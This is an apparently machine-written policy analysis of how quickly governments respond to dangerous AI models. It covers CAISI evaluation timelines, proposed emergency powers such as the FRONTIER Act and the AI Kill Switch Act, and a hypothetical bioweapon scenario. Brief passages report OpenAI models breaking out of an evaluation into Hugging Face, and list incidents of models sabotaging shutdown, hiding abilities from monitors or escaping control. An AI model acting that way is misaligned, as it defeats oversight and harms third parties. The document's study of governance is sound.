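CAISI's evaluations of a series of Chinese models are the best evidence of a real change in response times. The same body took the same kind of action each time, so the times are fairly comparable.

| Model | Released | CAISI published results | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 |
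| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 |

Much of the first delay came before CAISI had been told to do the evaluation. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the work responded to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which came out in July 2025, six months after R1, and told CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. By the time Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI had that instruction and a set of tests it had already used on DeepSeek. NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* five weeks after the model's release.

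The last drop, from 31 days to 7, is partly due to a narrower scope. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers general ability, hacking, biology questions and safeguards. CAISI finished it after 22 days and took nine more to publish it. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking, and its estimate of the model's overall hacking ability uses a single benchmark of 41 tasks. A partial result may still be more useful than a complete one that arrives later. The two institutes published the Kimi K3 assessment four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, when the company could still have changed its plans.

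### Five explanations

Several things might have made officials faster. Developers now brief them early, governments have standing bodies that can test a model, and officials can apply existing legal powers to a single company. Only a few companies control the leading models. The danger has also mostly been hacking, which is concrete and falls to agencies used to emergencies.

Existing legal powers cannot by themselves explain why some responses became faster, because they were there before the change. Officials need a legal power to issue a fast order, but they also have to want to use it. The best evidence for the argument from existing powers is the letter that took Fable 5 offline, since Commerce needed only three days and a statute from 2018. But the GDPR has also applied since 2018, and Italy's data protection authority let ChatGPT run for 120 days before using it. The response to the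 break-ins during tests is more direct evidence against the argument. The European Commission gained powers over individual developers in August, but four months later it had only sent requests for information.

The small number of leading companies does not fully explain why some responses became faster. The best evidence for this explanation is GPT-5.6, which the White House delayed by asking one company to wait. But in the winter of 2022, ChatGPT had no equivalent, and governments still responded slowly. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that this concentration also stops helping governments once a company publishes its model's weights.

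Early briefings are a better possible explanation, because they did become more common. The encryption warnings are the strongest example, since the NSA could warn the public before the companies' announcement only because the companies had told the government first. DeepSeek is the counterexample. It received an order almost at once, partly because it had told Italian officials almost nothing. For Fable 5, the crucial information came from outside the developer. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. Officials may act quickly whenever someone with inside knowledge can reach a senior official, whether or not that person built the model.

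The creation of testing bodies explains faster evaluations almost by definition, and AISI's six-day turnaround on Mythos Preview is the best example. DeepSeek R1 is again an exception, because the American institute existed in January 2025 but had not yet been told to examine Chinese models. Faster tests have not clearly led to faster orders. Italy acted against DeepSeek eight months before CAISI published anything about it, and CAISI's researchers reportedly thought well of the Fable safeguards that Commerce found inadequate.

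Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue in *The Next Mythos Moments* that Mythos's hacking ability was in some ways easy to deal with. Software makers such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks could use a private version to find and repair flaws, so a few weeks' notice may have been enough. Developing vaccines and stockpiling equipment take far longer, so an official who learned that a model could help design a pathogen would have much less to recommend in the first week.

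Mythos Preview therefore supports the hacking explanation best. Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve could summon bank executives on the day of the announcement because they had practical advice to give. There was even a rough way to budget for defence. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) quotes Drew Breunig's conclusion from AISI's results that defenders must spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them.

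The break-ins during tests also count against this explanation. They were hacking incidents with real victims, yet the Commission may have taken up to 80 days to question the two companies. Indonesia took only about two weeks to block Grok over images unrelated to hacking.

Early briefings and testing bodies, and to a lesser extent the nature of hacking, seem to explain most of the faster statements and evaluations. Briefings and tests do much less to speed up general rules. Officials learn about one developer's model from a briefing, but a rule also has to suit developers that did not brief them. Testing a model shows what it can do, but not where to set a threshold for all models. Governments can issue an order to one company without public consultation, but they usually have to consult before making a general rule.

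A statute also needs votes, and in June 2026 Axios described Congress as frozen on AI with the midterm elections approaching, although members of both parties had backed an AI safety bill in the House. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also thought a major AI law was unlikely that year. They wanted the executive branch to start preparing immediately, partly because a good law would need preparation too.

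### Counting regulatory events

One statistical analysis of the years 2015 to 2025 counts regulatory events instead of timing them. It combines news articles from GDELT, a global database of media coverage, with Google search data and a list of regulatory events that its author coded by hand. Regulatory events averaged 0.15 per month before ChatGPT's release and 1.00 per month afterwards. If the list covers all eleven years, there were about 14 events in the almost eight years before the release and 37 in the three or so years after it.

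The analysis also tests whether public attention follows the news or leads it. More searches for AI predicted more positive coverage later (p = 0.006, so a link this strong would rarely arise by chance). Neither positive coverage nor the amount of coverage (p = 0.905) predicted searches. The amount of coverage also did not help predict regulatory activity once the author accounted for searches. Regulation increased during the most favourable period of coverage in the data, which does not fit well with the idea that alarming news drives it.

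This evidence does not establish that attention causes regulation. The study's tests were inconclusive because attention, coverage, new models and new rules all rose together after 2022.

Individual cases do suggest that attention matters. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, write that Italy's data protection authority opened its ChatGPT investigation after "vast media coverage" as well as the data leak. Two years later, the authority's press release on DeepSeek, Garante privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), mentioned that millions of people had downloaded the chatbot within days. But three of the four binding acts in the first table followed bad news, namely the leak, the Grok images and the report of a way past Fable's safeguards. Favourable coverage may encourage governments to write rules, while bad news prompts urgent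 orders. A monthly total that combines the two could not show this difference.

A count of events does not measure speed. If twelve governments each respond to a model after two years, the count is high but every response is slow. The count also goes up when developers release more models or more countries take an interest, even if each response takes as long as before.

The same analysis does measure delays, for six milestones in language models, self-driving cars and protein prediction. It finds that China's first binding rule came 8.5 months after ChatGPT but only 5.0 months after GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Both delays end with the same set of rules, the interim measures of August 2023, so the difference doesn't show that China responded faster the second time. According to the analysis, a similar effect may appear in the EU, where one law covered several older capabilities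 at once. The averages also depend on how the milestones are grouped. China's median delay is 10.2 months under one grouping and 31 under another.

### Capabilities that drew little or no response

A table of response times mostly contains cases in which somebody responded. If governments respond to three capabilities in ten days each and ignore seven others, the average response time is ten days, even though most of the capabilities got no response. People also remember a model that became unavailable overnight better than one that stayed available.

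Governments have mostly responded more slowly to open-weight models. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, four days after the Commerce letter and while Fable 5 was offline. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the model rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at working as an agent and cost about half as much to run. CAISI found that the model's safeguards let it help build attacks on software, and that anyone running their own copy could bypass them. No government appears to have ordered restrictions on the model in response.

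One good reason is that GLM-5.2 was weaker than Fable 5. CAISI rated its hacking ability as equal to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a February model. But Chinese models were catching up. In April, CAISI had placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. GLM-5.2 matched an American model that was about six months old.

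Kimi K3 later completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that Mythos Preview had completed first. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. AISI published the Mythos result on 13 April, when central bankers were holding urgent meetings about the model. The Kimi result came out 101 days later and seems to have caused no comparable reaction. The weaker reaction was partly reasonable, because banks had already been warned and Kimi K3 succeeded less often. Still, the April response was probably faster partly because Mythos Preview was new.

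Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model before any government required it to. The company announced the model on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An expert quoted by Baptista and Chen believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay.

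In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese models. It cites an American developer's September finding that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. The committees estimate that removing such a model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. They draw a comparison with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, whose equipment a House committee warned about in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace equipment from Huawei and another Chinese supplier, ZTE.

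There was some official response to Chinese models. The NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory in September, which the committees used in their investigation. But by mid-October the government had neither banned Chinese open-weight models in general nor put their developers on its trade blacklist for distillation, as Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, explains. (Z.ai was already on that list.)

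A slow response can also prove useful. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to investigate and contain a break-in by OpenAI's models in July, according to *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). If the United States had banned the model in June, Hugging Face might not have been able to use it.

Models that companies use only internally are harder to include in any table, because outsiders may never learn that the capability exists. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn of "governance by streetlight", in which officials deal with whatever they happen to notice, while anything a developer conceals stays unregulated. They expect that some of the most serious future risks may come from internal use. Even for Mythos Preview, the best-documented case, outsiders don't know the date of discovery, so they can't calculate how long Anthropic had such a model before officials knew.

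Some official acts are also missing from the table because they have no public date. For example, the White House reportedly stalled a wider rollout of Mythos, partly because of a shortage of computing power. How quickly governments apply pressure in private is therefore largely unknown.

An older example from science is AlphaFold 2, a 2020 AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The event-count analysis found no binding rule specifically for this kind of AI in the US, the EU, Britain or China by the end of 2025.

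### Did politics set the pace in Washington?

In the American cases, the administration may instead have moved fast because it disliked the company involved. Transformer found it hard to tell whether the June letter was motivated by concern for safety or a wish to crush Anthropic. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspect that a company's relations with the government matter at least as much as its safety standards.

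Rivalries inside the government may also have mattered, because the speed of an order that needs only one signature depends a great deal on which official signs it. Axios reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had been out of favour and that the confrontation with Anthropic restored his standing. Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were in conflict over how to handle AI. David Sacks had stepped back from daily work on AI policy, and Sriram Krishnan, another architect of the hands-off approach, was about to leave.

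The response to GPT-5.6 is the main evidence against a purely political explanation. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration, but within two weeks of the letter to Anthropic, officials asked OpenAI to limit its model. Politics alone also does not explain the events of April well. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court, but the government's first response to Mythos Preview was to warn banks. Axios reports that Bessent's worries about the model led the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to help reopen communication with Anthropic.

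Neither point is conclusive. Anthropic was voluntarily holding back Mythos Preview in April, so officials had little to prohibit. OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties, but that difference could reflect either politics or the fact that Fable 5 was already on the market.

Better evidence would come from government records made before the letter. If CAISI had warned before 12 June that the weakness in Fable's safeguards was serious, the safety explanation would be much stronger. The political explanation would be much stronger if CAISI's researchers had dismissed the report or seen it only afterwards. If another developer, one on good terms with the White House, later released a model with a similar weakness, outsiders could also see whether it received the same kind of letter. The comparison would be easier if the administration published the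 criteria in its testing framework.

Comparing countries gives some evidence of whether American politics explains the faster responses, because other governments had no feud with Anthropic. The Bank of Canada met financial firms three days after the Mythos announcement, and AISI published its tests after six days, so faster statements and evaluations look like a general trend. Binding orders abroad do not show the same trend. Indonesia took about as long to block Grok as Italy had taken to act against ChatGPT after the leak. The three-day letter to Anthropic has no close foreign equivalent, so it is the fast response that American politics could most easily explain.

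## Costs of fast decisions and proposals for rules that can keep up

Three weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its ban on Fable 5, Leicht and Phillips-Robins argued that the US government would handle later emergencies worse if it kept improvising. An official who hears about a dangerous model but has no tests or defences ready can crack down on it or live with it, and they expected mistakes of both kinds.

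Some officials were already considering a crackdown in the spring, during the alarm over Mythos Preview. They floated strict licensing, and Kevin Hassett, the White House's economic adviser, wanted developers to prove a model safe before release, as drug makers do with medicines. Leicht and Phillips-Robins accept that some government review is probably necessary, but they doubt that a process with unknown standards and contested legal authority would make anyone much safer.

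Improvised decisions also rest on whatever evidence reaches officials. An executive who has watched a competitor lose its product overnight might hesitate to report a dangerous biological ability in the next model, since no federal law requires the report. Anthropic and OpenAI did tell the government about the weaknesses in encryption later that year, which suggests that this fear has been somewhat exaggerated so far. But that disclosure did not endanger a product already on sale, so it is fairly weak evidence.

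Leicht and Phillips-Robins' third worry is that power will shift to intelligence agencies and the military when civilian agencies cannot cope. Security agencies know their own fields, but they tend towards secrecy and central control and have little experience regulating domestic companies. Some of this shift happened before the article came out, when the June executive order let the NSA director decide which models the testing framework covers.

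### Dangers that a quick order cannot fix

A few weeks' notice was useful against Mythos Preview because software is quick to repair, but biological defences take much longer to build. Governments would need to screen orders for synthetic DNA and watch for new pathogens, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins think that even then protection would be far from complete. If officials relied only on holding back a model that posed a biological risk, they would have to do so until those defences existed, which could take years.

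Open-weight models leave less room for correction. A government can approve a closed model partly because of its safeguards, but anyone who downloads an open model can remove them. Testers therefore have to judge an open model as if it had no safeguards, and by that standard they might never clear a very capable one. If they clear a model by mistake, the government can't retrieve the copies people have already downloaded. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want CAISI to develop tests for this situation in advance. They expect that without such tests, security agencies will persuade political leaders that a ban is the only choice.

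Exports of advanced chips are also hard to reverse. A shortage could suddenly force the government to choose between military needs, allies and private companies, months or years after the decisions that caused it. Panic would also do damage, since the United States could end up keeping more chips than it has the electricity to run. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest settling the policy early, with few restrictions on allies and firm limits on sales of chips that would probably end up with Chinese developers.

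### The argument for restraint

Other writers conclude instead that governments should avoid early general rules and deal with problems as they appear. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) traces one version of this view to Adam Thierer, who argues for "permissionless innovation", in which the state enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock reject this as a complete policy for a technology with serious military uses, but they share much of Thierer's distrust of regulators' forecasts.

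Their best example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to get ahead of home copying. The Act regulated digital recorders, but the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost at once. They also cite California's vetoed SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, DeepSeek released R1, built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

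The SB 1047 example does not fully support the argument for restraint, because an outdated threshold would have left a capable model outside the law but would not have stopped anyone from building one. Nuclear power is a better example of harm caused by rules themselves. Winter and Bullock argue that overregulation kept it expensive, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution as a result.

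One advantage of improvised orders is that officials can drop them easily. Commerce withdrew its ban on Fable 5 after 18 days, and the studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban found that it reduced programmers' output by a few per cent at most. Congress, which passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, would take far longer to repeal a bad statute. This is a strong reason to keep numbers and technical definitions out of statutes, but a much weaker reason to avoid hiring testers or requiring reports, because those also make improvised orders better informed.

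### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock call their proposal "radical optionality". They think AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years, and that nobody can say which abilities or dangers it will bring. Building a competent regulator also takes years, so they argue that governments should hold off on most restrictions and spend heavily now on the ability to regulate later. "Radical" refers to the spending, since they would fund a measure even if it had a 95% chance of being wasted.

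The first step would be for developers to report test results and security measures to a government office, publish the less sensitive material and submit to audits. A federal law would protect employees who report a serious danger even if their company has broken no law. California gives frontier AI staff that protection only if their job is to manage catastrophic risk. Congress would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and more money, and agencies could keep a reserve of outside experts to call in during an emergency. Legislators would let an agency define what counts as a frontier model and update the definition.

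Much of this could begin as soon as Congress provided the money and authority. Reporting would need to be faster than under the Biden administration's abandoned proposal, which would have had about five companies each email the Commerce Department every few months. At the current pace of releases, a report on that schedule could easily arrive after the model's launch.

Winter and Bullock respond to the objection that a government with more regulatory capacity will find more reasons to regulate. They argue that elected bodies should supervise the agencies, and that testers and reports are hard to abuse. They deliberately propose no large expansion of emergency powers, partly because of the administration's treatment of Anthropic.

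That restraint makes the proposal safer, but the government may lack the legal power to regulate later. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examined whether American courts would accept a system in which developers need approval to release a model. They expect judges to apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance, and they do not think existing law provides it. NIST has no power to enforce its standards, and Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to secure supplies, not to restrict them. Unless Congress explicitly grants the power in advance, it would have to pass a new law before an agency could act.

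Even an agency with clear authority would be slow to write a general rule. According to Mark and Scher, White House review of a major draft can take 90 days, public comment usually takes 30 to 60, and review of the final text can take another 90. Together these steps can take 210 to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. If the agency also wants to send the same questions to ten or more companies or people, it needs separate approval. Mark and Scher say this can take up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 when the White House budget office's review is included. They urge Congress to exempt an AI regulator from these procedures, which would save months but reduce public scrutiny.

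### Rules that switch on and off

A legislature can avoid some of that delay by choosing something to measure, setting a threshold and deciding in advance what happens when a model crosses it. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes such triggers for AI that public bodies use themselves. A particular ability or pattern of incidents would automatically lead to stricter access controls, independent review or suspension. The paper also proposes revisiting the arrangements every three or six months. Nobody has tested the framework in practice.

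Liu gives a numerical example, though it concerns warehouse robots and jobs. A review would start if the robots' operating hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10%. It would also start if one company's platform controlled more than half of the automated work in a region. Liu chose the figures as illustrations and has no evidence that they are the right ones.

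A trigger for frontier models could be much quicker than that annual comparison, because a test score is available as soon as the test ends. For example, a law could limit access to any model that completes a simulated attack on a well-defended network. The limit could lapse once an open-weight model passed the same test, since restricting the original model would then protect very few people. Going by the lag that AISI measured for hacking tasks in July 2026, such a limit might last about half a year. (Its end would be bad news, of course, because the ability would by then be available to everyone.)

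Developers could game the measurement, for instance by training a model to score just under the threshold. Liu proposes using records that an auditor can check, having a third party verify the results and revising the thresholds regularly. These measures would help against a careless or mildly dishonest developer. Secret tests would help more, but then nobody outside the government could tell whether a restriction was justified.

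A more basic weakness is that a trigger responds only to what someone thought to measure. A legislator writing triggers in 2024 would have included biological weapons and probably hacking, but is unlikely to have included an unexpected weakness in the mathematics of encryption.

### A temporary power to stop a model

To respond to surprises, officials need a power that does not depend on a particular test. Two bills introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would create such a power. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a similar power, but only after something has gone wrong.

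| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Condition for an order | Present or impending catastrophic risk | A serious incident outside testing |
| What an order can restrict | Development, release or internal use | Running the model or giving users access |
| How long it lasts | 45 days at first; a final order lasts 90 and is renewable | No expiry date |
| First challenge | Fast hearing at which the government must justify the order | Petition within 48 hours; decision within five days |
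| Court review | Federal district court in Washington, then the appeals court | Federal appeals court in Washington; petition within 60 days |
| Maximum fine for defying an order | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

The FRONTIER Act sets roughly the same threshold for a catastrophe as California's SB 53. The danger must involve certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The secretary can issue the 45-day order on a preliminary judgement, but must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too imminent. The final order requires a written finding. Both orders must state their basis and the conditions for ending them. Unlike the EU's provisional orders, neither requires evidence that the developer has broken a rule.

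The AI Kill Switch Act covers incidents such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding an ability from a monitoring system, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behaviour. It would also require developers to maintain the technical means to shut a model down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) places the bill days after news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, but the bill's text has a drafting date of 13 July, about a week before OpenAI's disclosure.

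The bill might not even have covered that break-in, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and OpenAI said its models were taking part in an internal evaluation. The government could argue that a test stops being structured when the model leaves the test environment, but a clearer definition would be better than relying on that argument. Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, nevertheless cited such hacks as a reason to pass it by the end of the year, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

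Neither bill fits the Fable 5 shutdown well. The Kill Switch Act would not have allowed it, because there had been no incident, only a report of a way around the safeguards. The FRONTIER Act would have required Commerce to defend the order at a hearing, with evidence of a possible catastrophe. It would also become the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on those grounds. But an official who cited foreign espionage instead, as Commerce did in June, could probably still use export law and avoid the hearing.

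Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Kill Switch Act guarantees that the public, or a competitor trying to avoid the same mistake, learns why the government acted. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress receives every order, and under the Kill Switch Act, it receives a report on the incident and the action taken. A short public statement with the dangerous details removed would usually be enough to explain the decision.

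Congress has moved slowly. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the Kill Switch Act does not appear to have passed either chamber. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were also negotiating a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on developers and override state AI laws. On 29 September, one senator's objection stopped a separate bill on safety reviews, because the Senate can skip its usual procedure only if nobody objects. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

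### Free speech

A developer could challenge an order under either Act as a restriction on speech. Courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", in which the government stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher interpret the ruling to mean that the government must show direct, immediate and irreparable harm. They know of only one case in which a court blocked publication of an article on nuclear secrets, a magazine's account in 1979 of how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case after a newspaper printed similar information.

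Mark and Scher think a licensing system for models would face an easier legal test. They expect judges to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, and the text that people produce with a model, but probably not the weights, because those are instructions to a machine. Even if the First Amendment applies, courts can uphold a licensing system that has clear standards, makes prompt decisions, allows court review and requires the government to justify a refusal.

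The FRONTIER Act comes close to meeting those conditions, though "impending" is a loose standard for a risk that may be hard to estimate. The Kill Switch Act falls further short. Its five-day deadline is short, but a developer's petition fails if the secretary does not answer it. A developer might also argue that an emergency order against one named model is closer to the Pentagon Papers case than to a licence, and should meet the stricter test. No court has settled that question for AI.

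### How the aviation regulator grounds aircraft

American aviation law already combines immediate orders with later review. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds a dangerous fault in a type of aircraft, it can send an emergency airworthiness directive straight to owners and operators, which binds them on receipt. The FAA then publishes the directive, invites comments and can revise it. An airline can propose another way to make the aircraft safe and can ask a federal appeals court to review the directive.

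On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day the FAA issued an emergency directive that grounded about 171 aircraft until airlines had inspected them. It approved a detailed inspection procedure 18 days later, on 24 January, and the first aircraft returned to service two days after that. The export controls on Fable 5 also lasted 18 days. But in the Boeing case every airline knew from the start which part was suspect, and the directive applied to all operators of the affected aircraft, whatever their relations with the White House.

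The FAA can skip advance consultation because US law lets an agency do so for "good cause". Courts read this exception narrowly. Mark and Scher describe a case in which judges accepted it for rules that took licences away from pilots who posed a security risk, even though the agencies adopted the rules more than a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But a court blocked the federal mask mandate on public transport partly because the health agency had used the exception improperly. An AI regulator could rely on good cause in a real emergency, but a statute that expressly allows immediate orders would be safer.

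Aircraft differ from AI models in several ways that limit the comparison. The FAA approves an aircraft's design before anyone can sell it, so it already has the drawings and test records when a fault appears. The fault is also usually in a part that is not working as the engineers intended, which a mechanic can repair or replace. A model that helps someone make a pathogen may be working exactly as its training made it work, and reliably removing that one ability is much harder than replacing a part. Finally, the FAA can keep an aircraft on the ground, but an order against a model whose weights are already public would stop only the people who obey it.

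### Duties on the developer's processes

Legislators can also regulate how a developer works rather than individual models. Under this approach, which Winter and Bullock call management-based, a developer must reduce risks but can largely choose how. The EU and California already impose duties of this kind.

The FRONTIER Act defines large developers as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development. They must write and publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, protecting model weights, responding to incidents and deciding when to release a model or use it internally. They must then follow the plan and pay for an independent audit every year. The largest developers must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body with a government licence and access to unredacted records at any time. If that body decides that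 a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce.

The law would still take years to pass, and the minimum requirements for the plans would take another 180 days. After that, the duties would apply to every new model from the start, without the government having to write a new rule.

But a developer that writes its own plan can set itself an easy test. The minimum requirements and outside checks are meant to prevent this. They would probably catch a missing procedure or a promise the company had ignored, but they would be less reliable for judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which is the most important question. The Act defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest reviewers could easily disagree about whether they do. The developer also chooses and pays the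 reviewer. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they depended on fees from the banks whose securities they rated. The Act addresses this conflict through government licensing of the verification bodies and a yearly report to Congress on their independence.

The duties and the emergency power could also fail to cover dangerous models as training becomes more efficient, because they apply only to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. The new official in charge could raise that threshold by rule, but the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions no power to lower it. The Kill Switch Act starts with a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, the same sum as in SB 1047, but requires the government to update its definitions every year.

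### A dangerous ability 20 days before release

Suppose that on day 0 a company's staff find that its new model can guide a person with little training through making a dangerous virus. The company still plans to offer the model through its website on day 20. It is large enough for the FRONTIER Act's strictest duties to apply. The table shows what each design would allow if it had been law for some time.

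| Design | Day 1 | Day 20 | Day 90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radical optionality | Employees can safely warn the government; its testers can start if the company agrees | Officials have results and can ask for a delay | Any new general rule is still a draft |
| Trigger | Access limits apply at once if the law covers this ability | Limits continue until a reviewer clears the model | Limits lapse if new tests show that the safeguards work |
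| FRONTIER Act order | Verification body can alert Commerce, which can issue an order | The 45-day order blocks the release | A final order can still be in force |
| AI Kill Switch Act order | No power, because no incident has happened | Still no power | Order possible if an incident has followed the release |
| Process duties alone | Company must follow its own risk plan | Release is lawful if the plan allows it | Government can seek fines for a breach |

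On day 1, the response depends almost entirely on whether anyone outside the company knows about the result. A trigger has no effect if the company keeps the result secret, and the government cannot restrict a model it has not heard of. The FRONTIER Act's verification body is useful because it does not have to wait for the company to announce the result. If it concludes on day 1 that the danger is imminent, its referral is due by day 4. An order issued on day 4 would last until day 49, and a final order starting on day 49 would last until day 139.

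If the company promises to postpone the launch, it can reasonably argue that such an order isn't justified because the catastrophe is no longer impending. Commerce could accept the promise and keep the order ready. This would be the least burdensome outcome for everyone, provided that the company keeps its word and nobody steals the weights.

By day 20 the differences are much larger. Under radical optionality, officials might understand the danger very well but could still only make a request of the company. It might agree, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, but Winter and Bullock's proposal gives officials no new power to compel it. Under process duties alone, the company's risk plan would stop the launch only if it was strict enough. If the company broke its plan and released the model anyway, the maximum fine for one continuing violation would reach $70 million by day 90. The strictest duties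 apply only to companies with revenue above $5 billion, so some might decide to pay the fine.

At day 90, the two orders together have given the government 135 days, or about four and a half months, which is probably too short for a country to prepare its defences against a new virus. Unless the company has found safeguards that work, Commerce would have to renew the order based on a new finding, perhaps several times, and each renewal would make the temporary power look more like a permanent ban.

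If the company had instead planned to publish the model's weights on day 20, the government would have had to act before then. Under the Kill Switch Act, it could act only after an incident, when it would be too late to recall copies of the weights. A trigger or a FRONTIER Act order could stop the release, but only if someone had reported the result in time.
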